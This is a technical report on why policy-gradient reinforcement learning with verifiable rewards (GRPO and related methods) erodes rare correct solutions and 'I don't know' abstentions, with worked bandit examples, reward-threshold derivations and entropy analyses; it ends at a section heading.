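# Why policy-gradient training erodes rare but correct behaviours such as abstention

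## Verifiable rewards, policy gradients and abstention

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then put it through further stages to make its responses more useful. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes the better-rated ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer or by running unit tests on code. Nobody has to label responses by hand, and RLVR has become a standard way to train models to reason.

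### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A step of RLVR works as follows.

1. The training program picks a prompt x, say a competition problem.
2. The policy generates a group of N complete responses, or rollouts, each sampled independently.
3. A checker grades every rollout and returns a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else (a binary reward).
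4. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the model's weights makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as maximising J, which is only the expected reward over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. A checker that scores only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation, and it gives "I don't know" the same low reward as a wrong number.

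The checker is an ordinary program, so the algorithm cannot differentiate through it. Policy-gradient methods, which go back to work by Ronald Williams in 1992, differentiate the model's probabilities instead. These come from a softmax: the network computes a score z (a logit) for each option a, and

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so raising one option's logit lowers the probability of every other option. A language model applies a softmax at each token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Theoretical work often simplifies this by treating each complete response as one option in a single large softmax.

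For a given prompt the expected reward is Σ π(y|x) r(y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is an average over the policy's own samples:

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

Each update samples a response, finds the direction in weight space that makes it more probable, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the response's reward r. Subtracting a baseline from r greatly reduces the noise in the updates. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because ∇log π averages to zero. The advantage A, which is r minus the baseline, then replaces r in the formula, so a response that scores below the baseline loses probability.

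### The group as its own baseline

Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and uses the average reward of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The original experiments sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Later work used GRPO with a checker. The full objective also clips the update to limit how far one step can move a token's probability, and it penalizes KL(policy‖reference), which measures how far the policy has drifted from an earlier copy of itself.

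Suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts on one maths problem, two reach the correct answer, five reach wrong answers, and one ends in "I don't know". Under a binary reward, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each of the other six, including the abstention, gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the update discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a wrong answer.

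A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in this group would be +0.75 and −0.25. The division matters most when nearly all rollouts in a group get the same reward. It raises a correct rollout's advantage from +0.875 to +2.65 when one rollout in eight is correct, but only from +0.5 to +1 when four are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions whose rewards vary little. It adds that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from. Results about abstention can depend on which version the experimenters used.

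If all eight rewards are equal, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy losses, explains, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group then teaches nothing about the prompt, whether the model solved it eight times or failed eight times. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group is mixed and so carries a signal. If μ is the policy's success probability on the prompt, the chance is

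1 − μ^N − (1 − μ)^N.

For groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is about 99% when μ is one half, 34% when μ is 5%, and 8% when μ is 1%. If no response to a question can earn the reward, μ is 0 and the group is never mixed. This happens with unanswerable questions under a binary reward. A confident made-up answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero, so training on that prompt doesn't favour either over the other.

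### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in the debate over what RLVR does to a model's range of responses. Entropy measures the randomness of a choice. For the next token it is

H = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a),

which researchers usually average over the positions in many rollouts. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has entropy 0.69, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and a 99/1 split has 0.06. The figure is blind to content. It falls by the same amount whether the token that lost probability began a wrong calculation, an unusual proof or an admission of ignorance.

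Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy and pass@100 shows what the model can reach with persistence. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the value is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The difficulty is that p is unknown, and plugging an estimate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the report on OpenAI's Codex model, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Generate n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

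pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct response. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 subsets, of which 56 miss both correct samples, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. The plug-in formula with p = 0.2 would have given 0.67. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimator is only valid if the n samples are independent draws from the model on the same prompt.

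Chen and colleagues give an example of a programming problem that Codex solved with probability 0.005 per sample (its pass@1), though a hundred attempts would find a solution about 39% of the time. A rare correct solution like this is one that the checker would reward in full but the policy seldom produces. Pass@k detects such solutions well but can't detect abstention, because "I don't know" counts as a failure at every k, so guessing instead can raise a model's score but never lower it.

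### Three reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as a response that does not directly answer the question, for instance by expressing a lack of knowledge, stating uncertainty or explaining why the question can't be answered. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

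Abstention can have quite different causes. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts them into the query, the model's knowledge and human values.

**The question has no answer.** The question about the dog's dose is one example, as are questions with a false premise and questions that nobody has settled. Whether abstention is right depends only on the question, so dataset builders can label each question once. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable problems by deleting necessary context from ordinary maths questions.

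**This model cannot answer.** A person's birthday is a definite fact, but a model may well be unable to give it if it appeared only once in the training text, even if another model could. Questions like this can't have a fixed "answer" or "abstain" label, because the right response depends on the model's chance of being correct, which changes during training. If the model sensibly abstains at step 0 but could answer correctly by step 300, continuing to abstain would needlessly lose a correct answer.

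**The model declines a harmful request.** The model may know the answer but withholds it on safety or policy grounds. Developers train this behaviour with different data and for different reasons, and it is outside the scope of this report.

The boundaries between kinds of abstention are not entirely clear. Wen and colleagues classify requests for a personal opinion under human values, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues include subjective questions among those that call for abstention under uncertainty. Their benchmark also includes questions about events after the model's training data ends, which have answers that the model could not have learned.

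### When abstaining pays

Suppose the model's best answer to a question is correct with probability q. Under a binary reward, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever q is above 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states that on tests and benchmarks graded this way, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

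A ternary reward changes the comparison. It pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is above zero exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). This is the abstention threshold. With λ = 1 it is 1/2; with λ = 4 it is 0.8; with λ = 0 it vanishes and the model should always answer. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when λ = 1, for an expected 0.2 points, and abstain when λ = 4, where answering would cost it a point on average.

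The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The classical version charges 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and accepts a prediction only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as its example, which gives the same threshold of 0.8 as λ = 4. A designer can also start from the threshold t and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; by its own formula it should be 3.)

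Other papers reward abstention directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a reward of b for "I don't know", r for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct exceeds b/r. Adding λ to each value of the ternary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer) produces this scheme with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. GRPO removes the added constant when it subtracts the group mean.

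The group of eight from before shows what the penalty does to an update. These are its advantages, with division by the standard deviation:

| Rollouts in the group | Binary reward | Ternary, λ = 1 | Ternary, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +1.60 | +1.43 |
| 5 wrong | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.77 |
| 1 "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.99 |

Two of the seven attempted answers were right, which is well below either threshold, so both ternary rewards make the abstention more probable. Correct answers still gain the most per rollout.

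Chow's rule describes an ideal decision-maker, which training may not produce. The rule assumes that q is the true probability, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn against applying it to confidence scores estimated from data. The algorithm can also distort the reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that dividing by the standard deviation can remove the effect of the penalty's size once answers have become rare. With seven abstentions, one answer and λ = 4, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because the larger penalty also inflates the standard deviation. Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight, which moves the break-even point from 0.8 to 0.5.

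Abstention is often the right response, but usually an improbable one. Che and colleagues, for example, start their simulations from an overconfident policy that answers about 88% of questions, although its chance of being right ranges from 20% to 90%. There is evidence that RLVR makes models lose some of their rare correct solutions as well as some of their abstention. Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, base models solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that the RLVR stage lowered abstention in one openly released series of models. Does policy-gradient training remove abstention the same way it removes other improbable correct responses, or for a different reason?

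## How a policy gradient favours responses that are already likely

Training can make a rare correct solution less probable even when a binary reward gives it full credit and nothing in the objective penalises it. The simplest setting in which this happens is a bandit problem with a single prompt, a handful of possible responses with fixed rewards, and a separate adjustable logit for each response. We can calculate the average update exactly in this setting, so the result doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

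### The average update

Let p_i be the probability of response i, R_i its reward and J = Σ p_i R_i the mean reward. When the policy samples some response a, the derivative of log p_a with respect to the logit z_i is 1 − p_i if i is the sampled response and −p_i if it is not. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over what the policy samples gives

Δz_i = η (p_i R_i − p_i J) = η p_i (R_i − J),

where η is the learning rate. The sign depends on whether the response scores above the mean. The size also depends on p_i, because the policy produces response i only that fraction of the time. If two correct responses earn the same reward and one is twelve times as likely as the other, its logit rises twelve times as much.

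Suppose a model usually solves a problem by a standard method, occasionally by an unusual one, and sometimes abstains. With a binary reward the mean reward is 0.65. Repeated steps with η = 1 have this effect:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | First logit change | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 1 | 0.600 | +0.2100 | 0.681 | 0.910 |
| Rare correct | 1 | 0.050 | +0.0175 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
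| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.050 | −0.0325 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.300 | −0.1950 | 0.227 | 0.048 |

Accuracy climbs from 65% to 93% in ten steps, while the rare correct solution loses half its probability. Its logit rises at every step, but probabilities depend on how a logit moves relative to the others. For a small step,

Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j),

a standard identity that Plyusov and colleagues use in their analysis. The sum is the average logit change, weighted by probability, and in the first step it comes to about 0.067. The common solution dominates that average. The rare solution's gain of 0.0175 falls short of it, so the rare solution loses ground. On this prompt a correct response gains only if its own probability is above roughly 0.067/0.35 = 0.19.

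Abstention also loses probability, but in its case the logit falls, because its reward of 0 is below the mean. Here that is arguably the right outcome, since the model is correct about two times in three when it tries to answer. The most common failure shrinks fastest, so abstention's share of the remaining failures grows from 14% at the start to 27% after ten steps.

Rare correct solutions don't always lose probability. Suppose the prompt is harder, with probabilities of 0.15 for the common correct response, 0.05 for the rare one, 0.05 for abstaining and 0.75 for a single wrong answer. One step raises the rare solution to 0.057, because the dominant wrong answer loses so much probability. Even abstention rises slightly, to 0.054, although it received no reward. But the rare solution's share of the correct responses falls from 25% to 23.5%. A rare solution can therefore gain probability while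 the model is still mostly wrong and lose it later, once a more common solution dominates.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not prevent this. With a large group, the division multiplies every logit change on the prompt by the same number, here about 2.1, so the process speeds up but its direction stays the same.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding rule for many correct responses in the limit of very small steps. If y_i is response i's share of the total correct probability, that share grows when it is larger than Σ y_j², the chance that two independently sampled correct responses are the same, and shrinks when it is smaller. With shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the cut-off is 0.345, so the first two responses both gain share at first. But the cut-off rises as the first response's share grows, and it soon exceeds the second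 response's share, which then shrinks. In this noise-free limit, the correct response that was most likely at the start ends up with all of the correct probability. Wrong responses instead drift towards equal shares of a shrinking total.

### What a finite group adds

Actual training estimates the average from a small sample. Suppose that five of eight rollouts on the first prompt give the common correct solution and three give the wrong answer. Subtracting the group mean of 0.625 gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. The common solution's logit rises by 0.234 and the wrong answer's falls by the same amount. The logits of the rare solution and "I don't know" don't change, because neither response appeared and the advantages sum to zero. Their probabilities each drop from 0.050 to 0.046 when the softmax renormalizes, so the update has the same effect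 on an unseen correct solution as on an unseen abstention.

If one of the five correct rollouts had used the rare method, the method's probability would still have fallen slightly, to 0.049. The probability rises only if the method appears at least twice in the group, and the policy produces it only 0.4 times per group on average.

How often does an update leave a rare solution out? Let μ be the probability that the policy solves the prompt at all, and τ the probability that it does so by the rare method. Plyusov and colleagues work out the chance that a group has mixed rewards, and so changes the policy, yet contains no example of the rare method. For this event, which they call a tail miss, the probability is

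(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. Some of those groups produce no update because all their rewards are equal, and the other two terms remove them: groups in which every rollout is correct by a commoner method, and groups in which every rollout is wrong. With μ = 0.5 the formula gives these values:

| Probability of the rare method | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
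|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| τ = 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Groups of intermediate size are the most likely to change the policy without containing the rare solution. A group of two has equal rewards half the time, which leaves the policy unchanged and so does no harm. A group of 128 nearly always contains a solution with a probability of 2%. Groups of about eight almost always change the policy, and usually they don't contain the rare solution. For τ = 0.02, the probability of such an update peaks at 0.86, when N = 6. For rarer solutions, the peak is higher and occurs at a larger N.

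However, the formula only counts how often groups miss the rare solution, not how much each miss affects training. When a group contains the rare solution, that solution gets a larger boost than the average update would give it, which compensates for the misses. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected logit change is (N − 1)/N times the average update derived above, for any group size N. That factor barely changes beyond N = 8. A small group therefore mainly adds randomness. In some runs the rare solution happens to be sampled and reinforced, while in others it becomes so improbable that the policy stops producing it.

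Plyusov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. Correct actions earned +1 and the rest −1. One correct action started about seven times as likely as each of the others, and the correct actions together had a probability of about 0.63. The researchers ran the simulation for 1,000 steps with four random seeds at each group size, doubling the size from 2 up to 131,072. They tracked the total probability of correct actions and also how much of their initial probability those actions kept, without letting one action's gains offset another's losses.

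Total correct probability rose at every group size. Retention was high for small groups, collapsed for intermediate ones and was high again for very large ones. Retention was nearly complete throughout only with groups of 131,072, where the chance of missing a typical correct action is below one in a thousand according to the formula. That many rollouts per prompt would be too expensive with a language model, but each simulated action was also much rarer than a recognizable solution method. Plyusov and colleagues warn against treating the boundaries between these ranges of group size as predictions for real training. Caution is also needed because the simulation follows the gradient of the sampled actions' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities, which weights likely actions more heavily than the ordinary policy gradient does.

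They also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on mathematics problems at five group sizes. They sampled 800 responses from the untrained model on each of 256 training prompts and kept the 1% of correct responses to which it assigned the lowest probability, 1,263 in all. The last column gives the average fall in log-probability per token for these responses after training at each group size.

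| Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Fall in log-probability of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The pattern fits the theory, with the heaviest losses at N = 8. A fall of 0.68 means that a typical token in these responses became about half as probable. The explanation for the smallest groups is less convincing. If groups of two preserve rare solutions because they often produce no update, the model trained with them should also have learned much less. Yet its pass@1 rose from 10.9% before training to 36.2%, and the model trained with groups of eight did only about one point better. The evidence also comes from a single sweep on one model.

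Larger groups make rare responses more likely to be sampled, but they require much more computation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that a response with probability p takes about 1/p rollouts on average to appear once. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, average pass@1 rose from 45.4% with 8 rollouts per prompt to 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, then fell to 45.1% with 64, although the 64-rollout run generated about eight times as many tokens as the 8-rollout run.

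### Equal rewards, growing gaps

The objective itself does not prefer common solutions, despite the behaviour above. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that under a binary reward, any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses is optimal, because the expected reward is the total probability of correct responses, which can't exceed 1. A policy that always gives the same correct solution scores 1, as does one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred. Once the wrong answers are gone, the objective therefore favours neither concentrating probability nor spreading it.

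Which of these optimal policies training reaches therefore depends on the path it takes. For two correct responses, the average update gives

Δ log(p_1/p_2) = η (1 − J)(p_1 − p_2).

Training increases the lead of whichever response is already more likely. In the four-response example, the common solution starts out 12 times as likely as the rare one. It is 14.5 times as likely after one step and 38 times as likely after ten. Lochab and colleagues prove a result of the same form for GRPO, replacing 1 − J with the advantage of a correct response.

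If the advantage stays fixed, a wider gap produces a larger push, which is why they describe the divergence as accelerating. But the advantage shrinks as accuracy improves, so the divergence can slow. In the example, the log-ratio grows by 0.19 in the first step and by 0.06 in the tenth, even though the gap is wider by then. The process is self-reinforcing, but much of the damage on a given prompt happens while the model still has a lot to learn.

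Even when correct responses start out equally likely, training comes to favour one of them. Finite samples are rarely balanced, so one response gets more reinforcement by chance, which makes it more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small softmax policy that had three correct outputs. When one started out more likely than the others, GRPO concentrated the probability of a correct output on it. When all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO concentrated that probability on an arbitrary correct one.

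In the last stage, a response becomes too rare to sample. The chance that a group of N rollouts contains a response of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same form as pass@k, and is close to Np when p is well below 1/N. With eight rollouts and p = 0.001, that chance is 0.8%. Even ten passes through the training data, the number Plyusov and colleagues used, produce only 80 rollouts per prompt and a 7.7% chance of sampling the response. While it goes unsampled, the response loses a little probability whenever the sampled responses gain probability overall.

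A behaviour that reaches this stage is unlikely to recover within a normal training run. Lochab and colleagues call the stage irreversible, which is slightly too strong, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the behaviour is sampled by chance, that rollout can receive a large advantage, especially when most of its group is wrong.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse a bandit with several good options, each with a reward of 1, and one bad option with a reward of 0. They consider two algorithms without a KL penalty: REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With either algorithm, if the learning rate is small enough and training continues forever, then with probability 1 the policy ends up putting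 all its probability on just one of the good options.

The proof first shows that the probability of the bad option falls to zero. It then uses the facts that a good option gains more, on average, the more likely it already is, and that the updates stay random enough to break any tie. Together, these properties make the expected odds against the leading option shrink at every step until only that option remains.

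The theorem is about the limit and gives no timescale, which matters for GRPO in particular. A group in which every rollout is correct has zero advantages, so updates become rare as the bad option disappears and the final collapse could take a very long time. REINFORCE without a baseline has no such brake, since each correct sample earns a reward of 1 and keeps pushing its own logit up. The theorem also doesn't identify the winner. The most likely option has the best chance, but with finite samples another can overtake it. (Adding a KL penalty towards the starting policy changes the result: for REINFORCE, Dang and colleagues show that the good options then end up in the proportions they started with.)

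### A different update rule keeps the proportions

If the objective is indifferent among correct solutions, a different way of climbing the same objective might leave their proportions alone. Rad and colleagues describe one. An ordinary gradient step measures distance in the logits. A natural gradient step measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change, using KL divergence. For a bandit the resulting update, also known as multiplicative weights, is

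new p_i = p_i exp(η A_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(η A_j),

where A_i is the advantage of response i. In terms of logits, the change is η A_i instead of η p_i A_i. Equally good responses get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them never changes.

In the mathematics of Rad and colleagues, the difference is a single matrix. The ordinary update multiplies the advantages by the softmax Jacobian twice, once in turning rewards into logit changes and once in turning logit changes into probabilities. The natural gradient applies it only once. (They label this second version "GRPO with KL regularization", but the KL term compares each new policy with the one just before it. It is not the usual penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.)

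Applying both rules to the four-response example, and stopping each when it reaches the same accuracy, gives a fair comparison:

| Response | Start | Policy gradient, 73% accuracy | Natural gradient, 73% accuracy | Policy gradient, 93% accuracy | Natural gradient, 93% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.600 | 0.681 | 0.672 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Rare correct | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
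| "I don't know" | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Wrong | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 0.048 | 0.056 |

The rare correct solution now gains probability, and at 93% accuracy it is three times as likely as under the ordinary policy gradient. The methods in both columns optimise the same objective, so the solution's erosion comes from the update rule and from sampling.

Abstention does worse under the natural gradient. The ordinary update has little effect on any unlikely response, so it is slow to reinforce rare correct solutions but also slow to remove rare unrewarded responses. The natural gradient removes this delay, and the probability of "I don't know" ends up at 0.009 instead of 0.017. On a prompt like this one, switching to the natural gradient would protect rare correct solutions but speed up the loss of abstention.

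The guarantee for correct solutions also assumes that the advantage of every response is available, including responses the algorithm hasn't sampled. To estimate the natural gradient from rollouts when each response has its own logit, the algorithm would have to divide by each response's probability. A response with a probability of 0.001 would then get no update from most groups and a very large one from the occasional group that contained it.

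Rad and colleagues compare the effect of finite groups to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is from one generation to the next. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the group size. Drift can eliminate a variant that is at least as fit as the alternatives, and a natural gradient computed from small samples could lose a correct solution in the same way. The natural gradient would still remove the systematic push towards whichever solution is already most likely.

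### What the bandit leaves out

Language models don't have a separate logit for each response. A long solution has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any exact sequence has a tiny probability, so nearly every correct response would count as rare. Lochab and colleagues and Rad and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each "response" as a cluster of solutions that share a line of reasoning. This is sensible, but no parameter in the network corresponds to a cluster. Two methods that begin with the same ten steps share the token probabilities for those steps, so reinforcing one also reinforces part of the other. The bandit model leaves out this shared reinforcement, so it could overstate how fast a related method disappears.

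Most of the theory also leaves out the details of the optimizer. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on the average dynamics if the steps are small compared with the clipping range. But real training runs often make several updates on one batch of rollouts and use optimizers such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. A formula proportional to p_i is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

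Rad and colleagues analyse each prompt as its own bandit, and the other calculations above also follow one prompt at a time. The largest omission in these analyses is that a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update on one problem changes the probabilities on every other problem. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small transformer, with about 3 million parameters, to find its way through mazes, and accepted only one sequence of moves as correct for each maze. Pass@k on unseen mazes still often fell early in GRPO training before recovering. Because each maze had only one correct solution, competition between correct responses to the same prompt can't explain that drop. Updates on the training mazes must have made the right path less likely on some of the unseen ones.

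The omission is even more serious for abstention. Unanswerable questions produce no update of their own under a binary reward, so if each prompt had its own logits, the policy would abstain on them as often after training as before. If a model stops abstaining on unanswerable questions during such training, the change must come from updates on other prompts or from a part of the training other than the reward.

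## What training narrows: entropy, diversity and pass@k

Claims that RLVR narrows a model rest on measurements of next-token entropy, pass@k at large k or, in a few studies, solution coverage, which is the share of a problem's distinct valid solutions that appear in a given number of samples. These quantities often fall together, but each can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose a model always solves a certain problem by one of four methods, in responses of 100 tokens. The first token settles the method, and all four methods are equally likely. The other 99 tokens affect only the wording and have an entropy of 0.30 each. Training could change this policy in quite different ways:

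| | Average token entropy | Pass@16 | Solution coverage in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.31 | 1 | 0.99 |
| One method takes 97%, the others 1% each | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Wording becomes nearly fixed (0.05 per token) | 0.06 | 1 | 0.99 |

When the model comes to use one of the four methods almost exclusively, average entropy falls by only 4%, because 99 of the 100 tokens concern the wording. If the wording also became slightly more varied, average entropy would rise even as the solutions converged. When the wording becomes fixed instead, average entropy drops by 80%, although the model still uses all four methods.

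Pass@k stays the same through both changes, since the model solves the problem every time. It can also fall while mean coverage and average token entropy stay the same. Suppose two problems have two valid solutions each. Before training, sampling finds one solution to each problem; afterwards it finds both solutions to one problem and none to the other. Mean coverage is 50% both times, but pass@k drops from 1 to 0.5.

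### Entropy falls quickly unless something holds it up

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, which had previously been trained only to predict text, on mathematics or coding. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and kept declining towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

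Within each run, a simple curve related accuracy R on held-out problems to entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 goes with a rise in accuracy from 31% to 47%. Using up the remaining entropy adds only three more points, and accuracy stops at b − a, or 50%. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The coefficients hardly changed when Cui and colleagues switched algorithms.

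Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that performance stops improving when the entropy runs out. The fit alone can't establish this, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same run will trace some curve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, kept rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. For this model, at least, higher accuracy didn't require lower entropy. Cui and colleagues caution that their relation may not be universal, since researchers using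 other models or data have seen different entropy patterns.

Why does entropy fall when nobody intervenes? For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each option, a small policy-gradient step changes entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA),

where π is an option's probability, A its advantage and η the learning rate. The covariance is positive when the likely options are also the ones that score well. In the earlier four-response example, where a common correct solution starts at 60%, the formula predicts a fall of 0.073 in the first step (the exact figure is 0.087). On the harder prompt, where a single wrong answer starts at 75%, it predicts a rise of 0.081. The same algorithm can therefore raise entropy on prompts the model usually gets wrong and lower it on prompts the model usually gets right. When Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed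 positive throughout and was larger on easier prompts.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, dispute the precision of this account. They compared the covariance estimate with the measured change in entropy at individual tokens in three models, and the correlation never exceeded 0.05. Their own formula, which also includes clipping and the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. This is a serious problem for the covariance as a token-by-token predictor. It is less of a problem for the overall explanation, because Cui and colleagues compared averages over whole batches, and those did move together. The two groups also agree on the direction of the main effects:

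| | Token in a correct response | Token in a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy collapses when the two cases that lower it outweigh the two that raise it. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, entropy collapsed rapidly when the model trained only on correct responses and stayed high when it trained only on wrong ones.

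Ordinary training settings, such as the clipping range, can affect whether entropy rises or falls. Clipping typically keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 0.8 and 1.2. In a correct response, a token with a probability of 0.01 therefore stops gaining at 0.012, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens in wrong responses fall further, produced the worst entropy collapse of the clipping settings they tried.

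They also varied how many updates the algorithm makes on each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the rollouts are off-policy, meaning they come from a slightly older version of the policy. With the usual clipping limits, going from one update to two or four made entropy fall faster. The model earned more reward on the training problems, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one point and pass@64 went down. Models trained on a cluster of similar problems also usually ended with lower entropy than models trained on a random selection of the same size.

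He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found a similar effect from off-policy updates in models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. They also found that larger batches and larger groups made little difference to entropy, whereas Plyusov and colleagues found that group size clearly affected the probability of rare correct responses. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is what one would expect if average entropy mostly reflects wording and common choices.

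Entropy is also an unreliable indicator of performance. Jin and colleagues found that its rank correlation with accuracy during training was +0.63 on a test of instruction following, +0.42 on the 2024 AIME and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. Entropy did closely track the diversity of responses, and models with more severe entropy collapse were more overconfident. The training data was purely mathematical, but entropy also fell on prompts from other domains, to a lesser extent.

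### Pass@k and the dispute over the base model

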